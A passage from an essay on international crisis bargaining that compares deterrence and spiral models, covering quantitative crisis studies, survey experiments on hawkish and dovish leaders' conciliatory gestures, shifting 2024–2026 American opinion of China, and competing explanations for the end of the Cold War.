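Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, studied 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. He found that a defender's reciprocity in both diplomacy and military moves contributed strongly to deterring an attack. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down under pressure in the past, or if it had been intransigent in earlier confrontations with the same opponent. The harm from backing down fits the deterrence model, and the harm from intransigence fits the spiral model.

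*A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) uses Huth's categories and analyses the same crises, from 1885 to 1983. A defender's diplomacy was "firm-but-flexible" if it was neither bullying nor conciliatory. Its military conduct was tit-for-tat if it roughly matched the attacker's preparations. The earlier statistical work had treated the attacker's decision in isolation, whereas Signorino and Tarar based their statistics on a game in which the attacker first estimates whether the defender will fight.

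They then calculated the chance of deterring an attack in three imaginary crises, with most other advantages absent.

| Forces of the defender and its ally, compared with the attacker's | Neither strategy | Firm-but-flexible diplomacy | Tit-for-tat military moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One and a quarter times | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Neither strategy saves a hopelessly outmatched defender. Diplomacy seems to help only a defender that is already fairly strong, while matching the attacker's preparations can make up for a moderate weakness. The direction of these results is more believable than their size, and the jump from 0 to 100 per cent shouldn't be taken literally. The model estimates 21 quantities from 58 crises, so coding a few cases differently might change that jump a good deal.

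Researchers also dispute whether these crises are the right ones to count. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, reports that Huth and his colleague Bruce Russett judged deterrence successful in 34 of the 58 crises. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence and found at most two successes among them. In most of the others, they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender meant to fight. If they are right, some of the attacks that firm-but-flexible defenders appeared to prevent would not have happened anyway.

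### Newer evidence on the opening moves

In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) used a larger and more recent set of 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They recorded whether each of the first three moves was violent: the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's next move. This avoids the difficulty Leng had in judging a strategy from the whole crisis.

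They found that defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent opening without violence if the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. They argue this is because a strong state's restraint does not look like weakness. But a weak defender might also stay peaceful because it fears losing to a strong challenger. Challengers were also more likely to answer non-violence with non-violence if they had a good human rights record, or if they had an ally that had many other allies to protect and did not want one of them to drag it into a war.

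Only five of the 18 hypotheses that Beardsley and colleagues tested held up, so these results need some caution. Contrary to their prediction, states matched each other's conduct more closely when little was at stake, whether that conduct was violent or peaceful. The researchers speculate that a state can safely shoot back in a border clash that will not spread to the capitals. In 36 of the crises, all three moves were violent even though the actors felt little threat.

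"Non-violent" also covers many actions that aren't restraint. In September 2002 President George W. Bush gave Iraq an ultimatum about its weapons. Iraq responded by admitting inspectors, and the United States invaded the following March. The ultimatum counts as non-violent, as does Iraq's response.

### Why states choose their strategies

Governments do not choose strategies at random, so the ones that reciprocate may have had an easier task. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng 1993) found that the states most likely to reciprocate were democracies that were defending the status quo or had just changed it in their favour. Such a state needs only a stalemate to succeed, while its opponent has to make it give something up.

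An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that governments face moderate opponents in 50 crises and determined ones in another 50. Whatever the government does, moderate opponents settle 80 per cent of the time and determined ones 20 per cent. Governments reciprocate in 40 of the moderate cases and 10 of the determined ones, and bully in the rest. Reciprocating will appear to succeed 68 per cent of the time and bullying 32 per cent, although neither has any effect.

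Leng and Wheeler's finding about bullies partly answers this objection, since a bullying opponent is unlikely to be moderate. Selection can also work in the other direction. Fearon argues that a challenger that expects firm resistance will start a crisis only if it wants something badly enough to risk war. The most credible defenders therefore face the most determined challengers, which can make firmness look less effective than it is.

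The games described above leave out the possibility that rivals disagree about what a move is worth. Suppose each government values the other's concessions at only 80 per cent of what the other thinks they are worth, and matches the value it sees. An opening concession of 10 brings a return of 8, then 6.4, and by the fifth reply the concessions have shrunk to about 3.3. Neither side has cheated, but each thinks the other is being mean. Blows can escalate for a similar reason. In a 2003 experiment, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's fingers with the same force they had just felt. The force rose by more than a third at each turn, because people feel the pressure they apply less strongly than the pressure they receive.

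Rivals can also change the payoffs during a conflict. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* compares research on individuals and finds that aggression tends to deter others in the laboratory but provoke retaliation outside it. The paper suggests this is because laboratory players usually cannot increase their power to hurt each other, whereas a man losing an argument can fetch a gun. States can arm too, so experiments with fixed payoffs may make threats look safer than they are.

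### Whether to be firm first

The crisis studies do not show that restraint alone works, because a reciprocating state matches threats as well as concessions. Leng tried to separate their effects and found that reciprocating states did better when they showed resolve before making cooperative moves, combined rewards with threats, and made their intentions plain. In *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, Danilovic and Clare (2021) find that a strict rule such as tit-for-tat is unnecessary, and that crises end peacefully without one-sided concessions when both sides combine firmness with flexibility.

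Leng advises showing resolve first and Osgood advises beginning with a conciliatory step, but they had different situations in mind. Leng was writing about crises, in which a challenger has made a demand and is waiting to see whether the defender will give way, so an early concession looks like a response to the threat. Osgood was writing about a long rivalry with no deadline, in which a government can choose when to make a gesture and do so without appearing to give in to a threat. The evidence for his approach is thinner, resting mainly on laboratory games, event data and a few disputed episodes.

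The strongest support for the spiral model is the finding that bullying does badly even against bullies. Retaliation does not prove that the rival was frightened, since many greedy states would also hit back, but it does count against the belief that pressure alone produces compliance. Evidence that appeasing is less successful than reciprocating, and that resolve should come before generosity, supports the deterrence model. Its supporters have more trouble explaining why flexibility helps, since they would expect a greedy opponent to take it for weakness. Leng's *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816-1980* (1993) therefore concludes that a theory of crises needs both the realist's attention to power and the psychologist's attention to how people react to threats.

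Reciprocity is attractive to a government that does not know whether its rival is frightened or greedy, because it gives both kinds of state a reason to cooperate when they interact repeatedly over a long period. It works only if the government can still retaliate after the rival cheats. Kuwait could not have used tit-for-tat against Iraq in August 1990, because Iraqi forces occupied the whole country within about two days and any retaliation had to come from other states.

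## What conciliation costs a leader at home

Under Osgood's plan, a government keeps making conciliatory gestures for some time, even if its rival does not respond. Meanwhile, the leader has to explain to voters, legislators and generals why the country is giving things up and getting nothing back. Even if the leader is right that the rival is frightened and will eventually respond, voters cannot check this, and political opponents can say that the rival is taking advantage. A leader who expects to lose office over a gesture may not make it, even if it is the right approach to the rival.

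Some leaders seem to face less of this risk than others. In July 1971 President Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism, announced that he would visit China, whose Communist government the United States had refused to recognise since 1949. Some conservatives withdrew their support, and an Ohio congressman, John Ashbrook, ran against him in the Republican primaries but won few votes. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972 and won re-election by a landslide that November. The visit gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. The saying means that a hawk, a leader known for favouring military pressure, can make peace with an enemy more easily than a dove, who is known for favouring diplomacy.

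The visit alone cannot show that the saying is true, because no dove tried the same thing at the same time. Nixon also had advantages unrelated to his reputation. China had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969, so China and the United States both had a reason to improve relations with each other.

### Why voters might trust a hawk's gesture

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz explained the saying with a formal model in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). In the model, voters are unsure what the rival will do and how dovish or hawkish their own leader is. They want a leader who will cooperate with a cooperative rival and stand up to a hostile one. A dove who makes a conciliatory gesture may be a moderate who has judged the rival carefully or someone who would conciliate anybody. If the rival then exploits the gesture, voters have good reason to replace the dove with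 a hawk.

A conciliatory gesture can make a dove look more extreme to voters and a hawk look more moderate. Suppose that half of all doves are moderates, who would make a certain gesture in 40 per cent of situations, and the other half would always make it. If a dove makes the gesture, voters should put the chance that this leader would always make it at 71 per cent, up from 50. Suppose also that half of all hawks are moderates and the rest would never make the gesture. A hawk who makes it must then be a moderate.

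The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi offered a different explanation in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). A government knows things that voters do not, and voters can infer some of them from its actions. Suppose voters think there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would return a gesture, and the president receives an intelligence report that is right 80 per cent of the time. If a dove would make the gesture regardless of the report, voters learn nothing from it and their estimate should stay at 50 per cent. If a hawk would make it only after a favourable report, their estimate should rise to 80 per cent.

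Schultz added that although hawks are better placed to start cooperation, it is more likely to last when a dove starts it, because a hawk values cooperation less and so has less reason to keep it going when it runs into trouble. Nixon began the opening to China but left office without establishing full diplomatic relations. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat with a softer reputation, established them in January 1979 and faced more opposition at home than Nixon had. Senator Barry Goldwater sued him for ending the American defence treaty with Taiwan, and Congress passed a law committing the United States to keep supplying the island with arms.

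### Testing the hawk's advantage

Historical cases are hard to compare because hawks and doves choose different moments to make peace. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, avoided this problem with survey experiments that attributed the same gesture to either kind of leader. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one they ran in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans.

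Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when U.S. relations with China were very tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. The researchers chose at random whether the president was a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. For half of the respondents, he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there. For the others, he did neither.

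The gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if the president was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove.

Mattes and Weeks found evidence for both explanations above. When a hawk pursued conciliation, respondents were more confident that it served the national interest and more likely to see the leader as a moderate.

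In 2018, the two researchers thought the advantage they had found for hawks might help Donald Trump, who was about to meet the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Schultz, Sarah Kreps and Elizabeth Saunders argued that Trump could not count on it. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, because respondents learned in a sentence or two what sort of leader they had, whereas real voters may disagree about whether a president is a hawk. It also measured approval within minutes, before opposition politicians or television presenters could influence respondents.

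A hawk who makes concessions probably also benefits from the opposition's response. When the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, a lifelong nationalist, agreed at Camp David in 1978 to return the Sinai to Egypt, many members of his own party refused to support him. The Knesset still approved the agreement by 84 votes to 19, because most of the opposition Labour Party voted for it. If a Labour prime minister had agreed to the same terms, Begin would probably have led the campaign against them.

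### Why voters like toughness

Voters punish conciliation even though polls often find that they want less military spending and fewer wars than their leaders do. Friedman, in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues that voters judge a leader's character as well as the policy. They cannot know which crises a president will face, so they look for someone who will not back down, and they take hawkish positions as a sign of this even when they disagree with those positions.

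Friedman tested the argument on 1,000 Americans in 2021. They rated fictional presidential candidates who each took positions on five of 26 foreign policy issues. On a four-point scale of leadership strength, candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than those with five dovish ones. But respondents agreed with both kinds of candidate about equally. The hawkish position made a candidate look stronger on all 26 issues. For example, candidates who wanted to keep troops in Afghanistan looked stronger than those who wanted to withdraw them, although respondents liked staying no better than withdrawing, and possibly less.

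Real elections show the same pattern. In surveys from 1980 to 2008, voters thought the candidate who would spend more on defence was the stronger leader, and they were more likely to vote for that candidate even after Friedman accounted for their own views on spending. The effect was modest, but it could still decide a close election. A typical difference between the candidates on defence changed ratings of their strength about a seventh as much as a typical difference in the voter's party loyalty.

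John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign shows that politicians understand how foreign policy can improve their image. Only 22 per cent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defence, yet Kennedy made a military build-up his main foreign policy difference with Nixon. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who advised the campaign, wrote that particular positions would not directly move many votes and that Kennedy should use foreign affairs to improve his image. Soviet leaders could not know how much of the promised build-up was for show, and according to the spiral model, they would have taken it as a threat.

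### How the same gesture looks abroad

A conciliatory gesture also has to persuade the rival. Voters at home use the leader's reputation to judge whether the gesture is wise, while the rival uses it to judge whether the gesture is sincere. A hawk's record gives the rival reason to doubt that it is.

Suppose a government thinks that 80 per cent of foreign doves and 30 per cent of foreign hawks want only security. Leaders who want only security make a small gesture 60 per cent of the time, while greedy leaders make it 30 per cent of the time, hoping to catch the other side off guard. After seeing the gesture, the government should think there is an 89 per cent chance that a dove wants only security, but only a 46 per cent chance that a hawk does. A larger gesture ought to narrow the gap, because fewer greedy leaders would risk it. If only 10 per cent of them did, while leaders who want only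 security still made it 60 per cent of the time, the chances would rise to 96 per cent for the dove and 72 per cent for the hawk.

In a 2022 study, Mattes and Weeks tested both predictions on Americans. This time a fictional Russian leader, either a hawk or a dove, announced that Russia was closing military bases in the Arctic, and respondents said whether the United States should close some of its own. The United States began with nine bases to Russia's seven in one experiment (2,186 respondents) and seven to Russia's nine in the other (2,389 respondents).

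| Local balance at the start | Russian gesture | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | Closes one of seven bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States stronger | Closes five of seven bases | 45% | 12 points |
| United States weaker | Closes one of nine bases | 18% | Under 3 points |
| United States weaker | Closes seven of nine bases | 44% | 6 points |

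When the United States was stronger, a dove had a clear advantage. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to believe that a dove who made the small gesture wanted peace. When the United States was weaker, they were just as ready to believe the dove but did not want to act on that belief. After the small gesture, Russia would still have had eight bases to America's seven, so closing any American bases would have widened the gap. The large gesture left Russia with only two bases, and support for responding more than doubled.

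The dove's advantage did not shrink significantly when the gesture was larger. Closing five of seven bases is a serious sacrifice, but respondents still trusted a hawk who did it less than a dove who did. This is some evidence against the theory of costly signals, which holds that a leader can make up for a bad reputation by giving up enough. A still larger gesture might work, though few leaders could risk it.

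Together, the two studies suggest that the leader best able to win support at home for a peace offer may be the one the rival is least ready to believe. The best pairing may be a hawk in the country where conciliation is politically harder and a dove in the other. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the usual example.

The history is mixed. Willy Brandt in West Germany and Kim Dae-jung in South Korea were doves who improved relations with long-standing enemies, while overtures to the United States from Fidel Castro and from Iran's Mahmoud Ahmadinejad came to little. But Mao Zedong told Nixon in Beijing that he was comparatively happy when people on the right came to power. Mao evidently thought that a hawk could deliver what he promised. A dove's sincerity does little to reassure a rival that expects the dove's legislature to reject the agreement.

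As Mao's remark suggests, foreign officials may judge a leader differently from the respondents in these experiments. Respondents had only a few paragraphs to read, whereas a foreign government has intelligence reports, years of dealings with the leader and often a private channel for asking questions. Officials may also understand the other side's politics well enough to prefer a hawk. Mattes and Weeks found that respondents who resembled political elites in education, income and interest in politics reacted much like everyone else. That is some reassurance, but these respondents were not responsible for their country's safety, and none of them were Russian or Chinese. The experiments are evidence about how the American public might receive a Russian gesture, and applying them to how Chinese leaders would receive an American one takes a good deal of guesswork.

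Survey experiments also don't capture the conciliatory gestures that leaders never make. If doves know that conciliation will hurt them at home, they may attempt it only when they expect the rival to welcome it. Their record of conciliation would then look better than their reputation alone could explain.

### Paying for support with weapons

Doves can overcome their disadvantage by winning over hawks at home, which usually requires concessions. Kennedy had to promise vigorous underground testing and readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere before the American Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the test ban treaty of 1963. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In 2010 Barack Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons while he sought Republican votes for New START, an arms control treaty with Russia. Kreps, Saunders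 and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that doves generally have to offer more military spending than hawks do to get such agreements approved.

When a leader approves a weapons programme to win support for a treaty at home, the programme can defeat part of the treaty's purpose. The rival sees both and may reasonably wonder which reflects the government's intentions. If it concludes that the leader approved the programme only to secure the treaty, the damage is small. But according to the spiral model, frightened governments seldom interpret a rival's actions so generously.

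### Whether rivals exploit a divided country

A leader who conciliates a rival despite opposition at home may split the country, and American officials often warn that adversaries take advantage of division. The deterrence model partly supports this fear, since a government fighting its own opposition may look too weak or distracted to resist. Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, found little evidence that adversaries exploit division in this way.

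In a March 2022 survey of 2,046 adults in mainland China, half the respondents first read about extreme partisan division in the United States, in text adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. These respondents were no more likely than the others to want an assertive policy towards the United States, even over Taiwan or the South China Sea. On average, respondents expected the United States to become slightly weaker in the next few years, but reading about its divisions did not significantly change this expectation.

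Myrick and Wang examined how eight rival governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, behaved after a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. These governments became more hostile to the United States than to other countries, but the added hostility was mainly criticism and mockery, and it disappeared within about two weeks. The study would have missed any effects that took more than two months to appear.

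These findings concern division in general and come from a period when the two American parties largely agreed about China. Myrick and Wang warn that rivals might behave differently if the parties split over how to treat them. Division could also undermine reassurance even if it doesn't tempt anyone to attack. A rival has less reason to make concessions for an agreement if it expects the next president to abandon it, as happened to Iran when the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal.

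### American opinion of China in 2026

Public opinion on China limits what an American president can offer, and it has changed quickly. In 2019 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 68 per cent of Americans preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power. In 2024 it found no majority for cooperation in either party or among independents, and only 28 per cent of Republicans were in favour (Chicago Council on Global Affairs 2024). By September 2026 opinion had turned again, and more than half of the public, including a growing number of Republicans, supported cooperation and engagement, according to the Council's latest survey (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

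Other pollsters have found the same movement. According to YouGov, 35 per cent of Americans want a closer relationship with China and 15 per cent want a more distant one. Three years earlier, 33 per cent wanted more distance. In *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, Silver and Clancy (2026) report Pew Research Center figures on whether Americans regard China as an enemy.

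| Share calling China an enemy | 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 59% | 45% | 44% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Republicans' views of China differ by age almost as much as Americans' views differ by party. Among Republicans aged 50 and over, 55 per cent call China an enemy, compared with 32 per cent of younger Republicans. A Republican president who conciliates China therefore risks losing the most support among the party's older members.

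The reaction at home also depends heavily on what the leader offers. In Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveys from March and May 2026, majorities of Americans favoured lower tariffs in return for larger Chinese purchases of farm goods (*Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 2026). Yet six in ten Republicans wanted to reduce trade with China even if prices rose, and seven in ten wanted to limit the number of Chinese students, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), published when President Trump was about to leave for Beijing that May.

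The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 60 per cent of Americans and 61 per cent of Chinese favour cooperating with the other country when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. Leaders on both sides could probably defend a mixture of firmness and reassurance more easily than either alone, though the position these respondents chose is vague enough to cover almost any policy.

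Trump's overtures to China also show how party loyalty can complicate the hawk's advantage. Silver and Clancy found in March 2026 that 71 per cent of Republicans but only 11 per cent of Democrats were confident that he could make good decisions about China. Democrats are the voters most in favour of better relations, but because so few of them trust his decisions on China, they may support the policy without giving him credit for it.

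Warmer opinion makes conciliation easier, but probably by less than the polls suggest. Mattes and Weeks ran their first experiment in the spring of 2017, when 43 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of China, according to Pew, compared with 27 per cent in March 2026. Pew has changed from telephone to online surveys, which seem to produce lower figures. In early 2020, the telephone survey gave 27 per cent and the online survey 19 per cent. Even allowing for that, Americans liked China better in 2017 than they do now, and participants in the experiment still disapproved when a hypothetical president withdrew troops from the Arctic. A president has to make specific concessions, such as withdrawing particular troops, which people don't have to consider when they tell a pollster they favour cooperation.

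## Did strength or reassurance end the Cold War?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev are the usual example of a hawk and a dove making peace, and supporters of both models cite them as evidence. In the deterrence account, Reagan's military build-up convinced Soviet leaders that they could not win an arms race, so they gave in. In the spiral account, Gorbachev ended the spiral by making concessions that a greedy state would not have made. Both accounts fit the order of events, because the build-up came before the concessions and the concessions came before the settlement.

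| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1979 | The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, and NATO decides to put new American missiles in Western Europe while offering talks |
| 1980–86 | American military spending rises by about half |
| March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence programme |
| November 1983 | NATO practises the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise, Able Archer 83; the new missiles begin to arrive and Soviet negotiators walk out of talks |
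| January 1984 | Reagan gives a speech about the two countries' common interest in peace |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| August 1985 | The Soviet Union stops testing nuclear weapons, but resumes in February 1987 because the United States has not joined in |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
| May 1988 to February 1989 | Soviet troops leave Afghanistan |
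| December 1988 | Gorbachev announces at the United Nations that he will cut 500,000 troops |
| 1989 | Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet army does not intervene |
| October 1990 | Germany unites inside NATO |

People who argue about these events often merge three questions: why the Soviet government wanted to reduce its commitments, why it chose to conciliate the West, and why Western governments came to believe it was sincere. One cause need not explain all three. A shortage of money might explain why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army, but it gave American officials no reason to trust him. Suri (2024) similarly separates an early crisis that weakened old orthodoxies, the policy choices that followed, and the eventual transformation. He adds that most policymakers did not fully understand where their decisions would lead.

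Historians and political scientists have offered four main explanations, which differ in what they predict about timing.

| Explanation | What should happen, and when |
|---|---|
| American pressure | Soviet policy softens as American spending rises, or Soviet spending surges until the country can no longer afford it |
| Soviet economic decline | Soviet leaders start to economise before Reagan takes office, and retrench faster as the economy worsens |
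| Soviet reassurance | American opinion changes after steps that a greedy state would avoid, but hardly at all after cheap ones |
| New ideas and personal diplomacy | Soviet policy changes when people with different ideas reach the leader, even if the economy and the military balance stay the same |

### American pressure

Reagan wrote in his memoir that the Soviet Union could never win the arms race because "we could outspend them forever". The Moscow Times (2018), which quotes the passage, reports that American military spending rose about 53 per cent after inflation, from $402.5 billion in 1980 to $615.6 billion in 1986. The historian William Inboden defends Reagan's approach in *The Peacemaker* (2022). *The Myth of Reagan's Cold War Toughness Haunts American Foreign Policy*, a critical article in The New Republic, summarises him as arguing that tough defence policies and "peace through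 strength" ended the Cold War.

A directive that Reagan signed in January 1983 set out such aims. It committed the American government to reversing Soviet expansion over time, promoting change inside the Soviet Union and making only strictly reciprocal agreements. It is less clear that Reagan directed policy closely. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) quotes his longtime friend and adviser Martin Anderson, who wrote that Reagan "made no demands, and gave almost no instructions". Pressure could still have worked without his close supervision, so the Soviet response is a better test of whether it did.

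In August 1981 the CIA's *Prospects for Accelerated Soviet Defense Effort* reported that Soviet officials had been promising for months, in public and in private, to match the American build-up. But Soviet spending did not surge. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported American intelligence estimates that Soviet spending on weapons grew by about 1 per cent a year from 1975 to 1981. The CIA thought this rate continued through 1984, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year from 1982 to 1984. In a press report that the CIA later released, Senator William Proxmire complained that Soviet weapons purchases had been stagnant for seven years and that Washington was acting as though nothing had changed.

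These were estimates of a secret budget, and another CIA paper reported signs, based on weaker evidence, that total military spending was growing faster. Still, the estimates count against the popular idea that Reagan bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it into an arms race. Its military burden was already enormous when he took office.

The Soviet government first responded to American pressure by planning for more weapons, as the spiral model predicts. An opinion article from History News Network recounts that after the American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet government resumed deploying its SS-20 missiles and moved nuclear submarines closer to the American coast. In late 1984 it wrote a 45 per cent rise in military spending, or nearly 8 per cent a year, into its next five-year plan. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) instead attribute the increase to Gorbachev, who they say reversed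 a cap on spending that his predecessors had kept.

Podvig's research note *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* traces much of the American build-up to Soviet missile deployments in the 1970s, which persuaded American analysts that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

Reagan seems to have recognised part of the spiral after the autumn of 1983. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the possibility that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for an attack. But Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many of them were genuinely afraid of the United States. He softened his tone in a speech in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power and before Soviet policy softened.

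American arms policy changed less than the tone. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) draws on archives to describe how Reagan's officials borrowed the language of "strategic stability" after a backlash against the build-up. They called their own new weapons, including SDI, stabilising and played down how well those weapons could destroy Soviet forces. They called the Soviet weapons they wanted to reduce destabilising. Soviet officials would have had good grounds to suspect that the United States still wanted an advantage.

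The best evidence that American pressure helped end the Cold War is Soviet leaders' fear of what would come next. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it". Brooks and Wohlforth quote this as evidence of Soviet economic weakness, but the weakness mattered because a richer rival was still competing. The United States also gained something to trade by deploying missiles in Europe, which the Soviet Union could then get removed by giving up its own. When Reagan proposed this "zero option" in 1981, the American missiles were not yet in place, so the Soviet Union would have given up existing missiles in return for a promise not to deploy any.

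SDI is a weaker case, though many people credit it with confronting the Soviet Union with a technological challenge it could not meet. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig examined Soviet documents and found that Soviet leaders were seriously concerned about the programme, but that it was not decisive in advancing arms control. Much of his new evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the party's Central Committee. An earlier version, Podvig (2013), concludes that SDI seriously complicated the negotiations. For example, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, but failed because Gorbachev wanted limits on SDI testing and Reagan refused. The INF Treaty became possible after Gorbachev stopped insisting on those limits.

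American pressure also does not easily explain why Soviet policy changed when it did. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced the build-up at its height and conceded little. Gorbachev made his largest concessions in 1987 and 1988, after Congress had stopped the growth in American defence spending. A defender of Reagan could reply that pressure takes time to work, or that it helped bring a reformer to power, though the Politburo had its own reasons to want a younger man after three leaders had died in 28 months.

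### Soviet economic decline

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Soviet leaders changed their policy mainly because they could no longer afford the old one. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell by half between 1975 and 1980. Over the ten years before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Britain had lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, and British leaders found that alarming enough to rethink their foreign policy.

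The Soviet Union was also in a worse position than Britain had been. The CIA estimated that its economy was never more than 57 per cent as large as America's, and many economists think even that was too generous. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of its output, at least four times the American share. Its allies in Eastern Europe needed growing subsidies, and the world's most advanced economies were all on the other side. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, compared with more than 8.6 million made in the United States.

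The early timing fits well with the view that relative decline led the Soviet Union to retrench. By 1980, before Reagan took office, Soviet leaders were voicing worries about this decline in Politburo meetings. They ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging Communist rule there, because they thought they lacked the means. Wohlforth sees the same reluctance in Gorbachev's refusal to use force in 1989. These decisions suggest that the wish to retrench began before Gorbachev and owed little to Reagan.

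The timing of Soviet policy changes near the end of the Cold War also fits this explanation. Gorbachev began by trying to speed up economic growth, escalate the war in Afghanistan and send more arms to allies in the Third World. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that he turned to radical policies only in 1988, when his attempt to speed up growth had clearly failed.

| Year | Budget deficit, share of output | Government's internal debt, share of output |
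|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.4% | 20% |
| 1987 | 6.2% | 22% |
| 1988 | 8.8% | 36% |
| 1989 | 11% | 43% |
| 1990 | 14% | 55% |

But Gorbachev took some important steps before the worst of these figures. He began releasing dissidents in 1986 and separated the INF talks from the dispute over SDI in February 1987. His own programme also produced much of the deficit, so the growing shortage of money in 1988 and 1989 was partly a result of his choices and cannot fully explain them.

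Decline explains well why the Soviet Union wanted to retrench, but it explains less about how it did so. A government that expects to fall behind may be tempted to fight while it still can, as Japan did in 1941. Nuclear weapons made a war suicidal, and Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that the weapons also made retrenchment safer, because the Soviet Union could deter an invasion with fewer tanks. But a poorer Soviet Union could still have abandoned distant allies while holding Eastern Europe by force, or refused to cut its army until NATO agreed to do the same.

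Wohlforth thinks realist theory predicts Gorbachev's choice, because a declining state does best to appease a stronger rival. Brooks and Wohlforth add that Gorbachev's conservative and liberal critics also wanted to cut the costs of empire, so another leader would probably have retrenched too.

Gorbachev's behaviour suggests that the agreement did not extend to his method. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, has released records of how he prepared his speech to the United Nations. Until the autumn of 1988, the Soviet position was that both alliances should cut their forces in Europe. In late October, Gorbachev decided to make cuts unilaterally, and he consulted only a few advisers. When he told the full Politburo on 3 November, with the defence minister in the room, he mentioned only at the end that the cuts would be unilateral and gave no figures.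 He would have had little reason to be so guarded if he had expected everyone to agree.

### Ideas and personal diplomacy

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the "new thinkers", the reformers around Gorbachev who believed that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by making others insecure. Their belief was close to the idea of the security dilemma, and some of them had reached it through contact with Western researchers and politicians.

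In *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994), Thomas Risse-Kappen traced how the idea of "common security", which holds that rivals can be safe only together, reached the Soviet Union. Western European social democrats and peace researchers developed the idea, and Soviet specialists met them at conferences and on international commissions. Because power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated, an idea could change policy if it persuaded the leader, but had almost no effect until then. This explains why ideas circulating by 1982 had little effect before 1985.

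Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises the role of scientists. In 1986, during the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, although Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspection. Such contacts also seem to have influenced the troop cuts. Georgy Arbatov, who had served with Western politicians on a commission that promoted common security, suggested to Gorbachev in June 1988 that a one-sided reduction, perhaps in tanks, would impress Europeans and speed up talks with the next American president.

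It is hard to tell how much such advice mattered. Brooks and Wohlforth think that economic trouble made Gorbachev receptive to it, and they note that he began relying on the more radical new thinkers only in 1988. That would make the ideas partly a product of decline. But economic trouble gave Gorbachev no reason to think that the West would respond to concessions without exploiting them. He needed such a reason, and the new thinkers could provide one.

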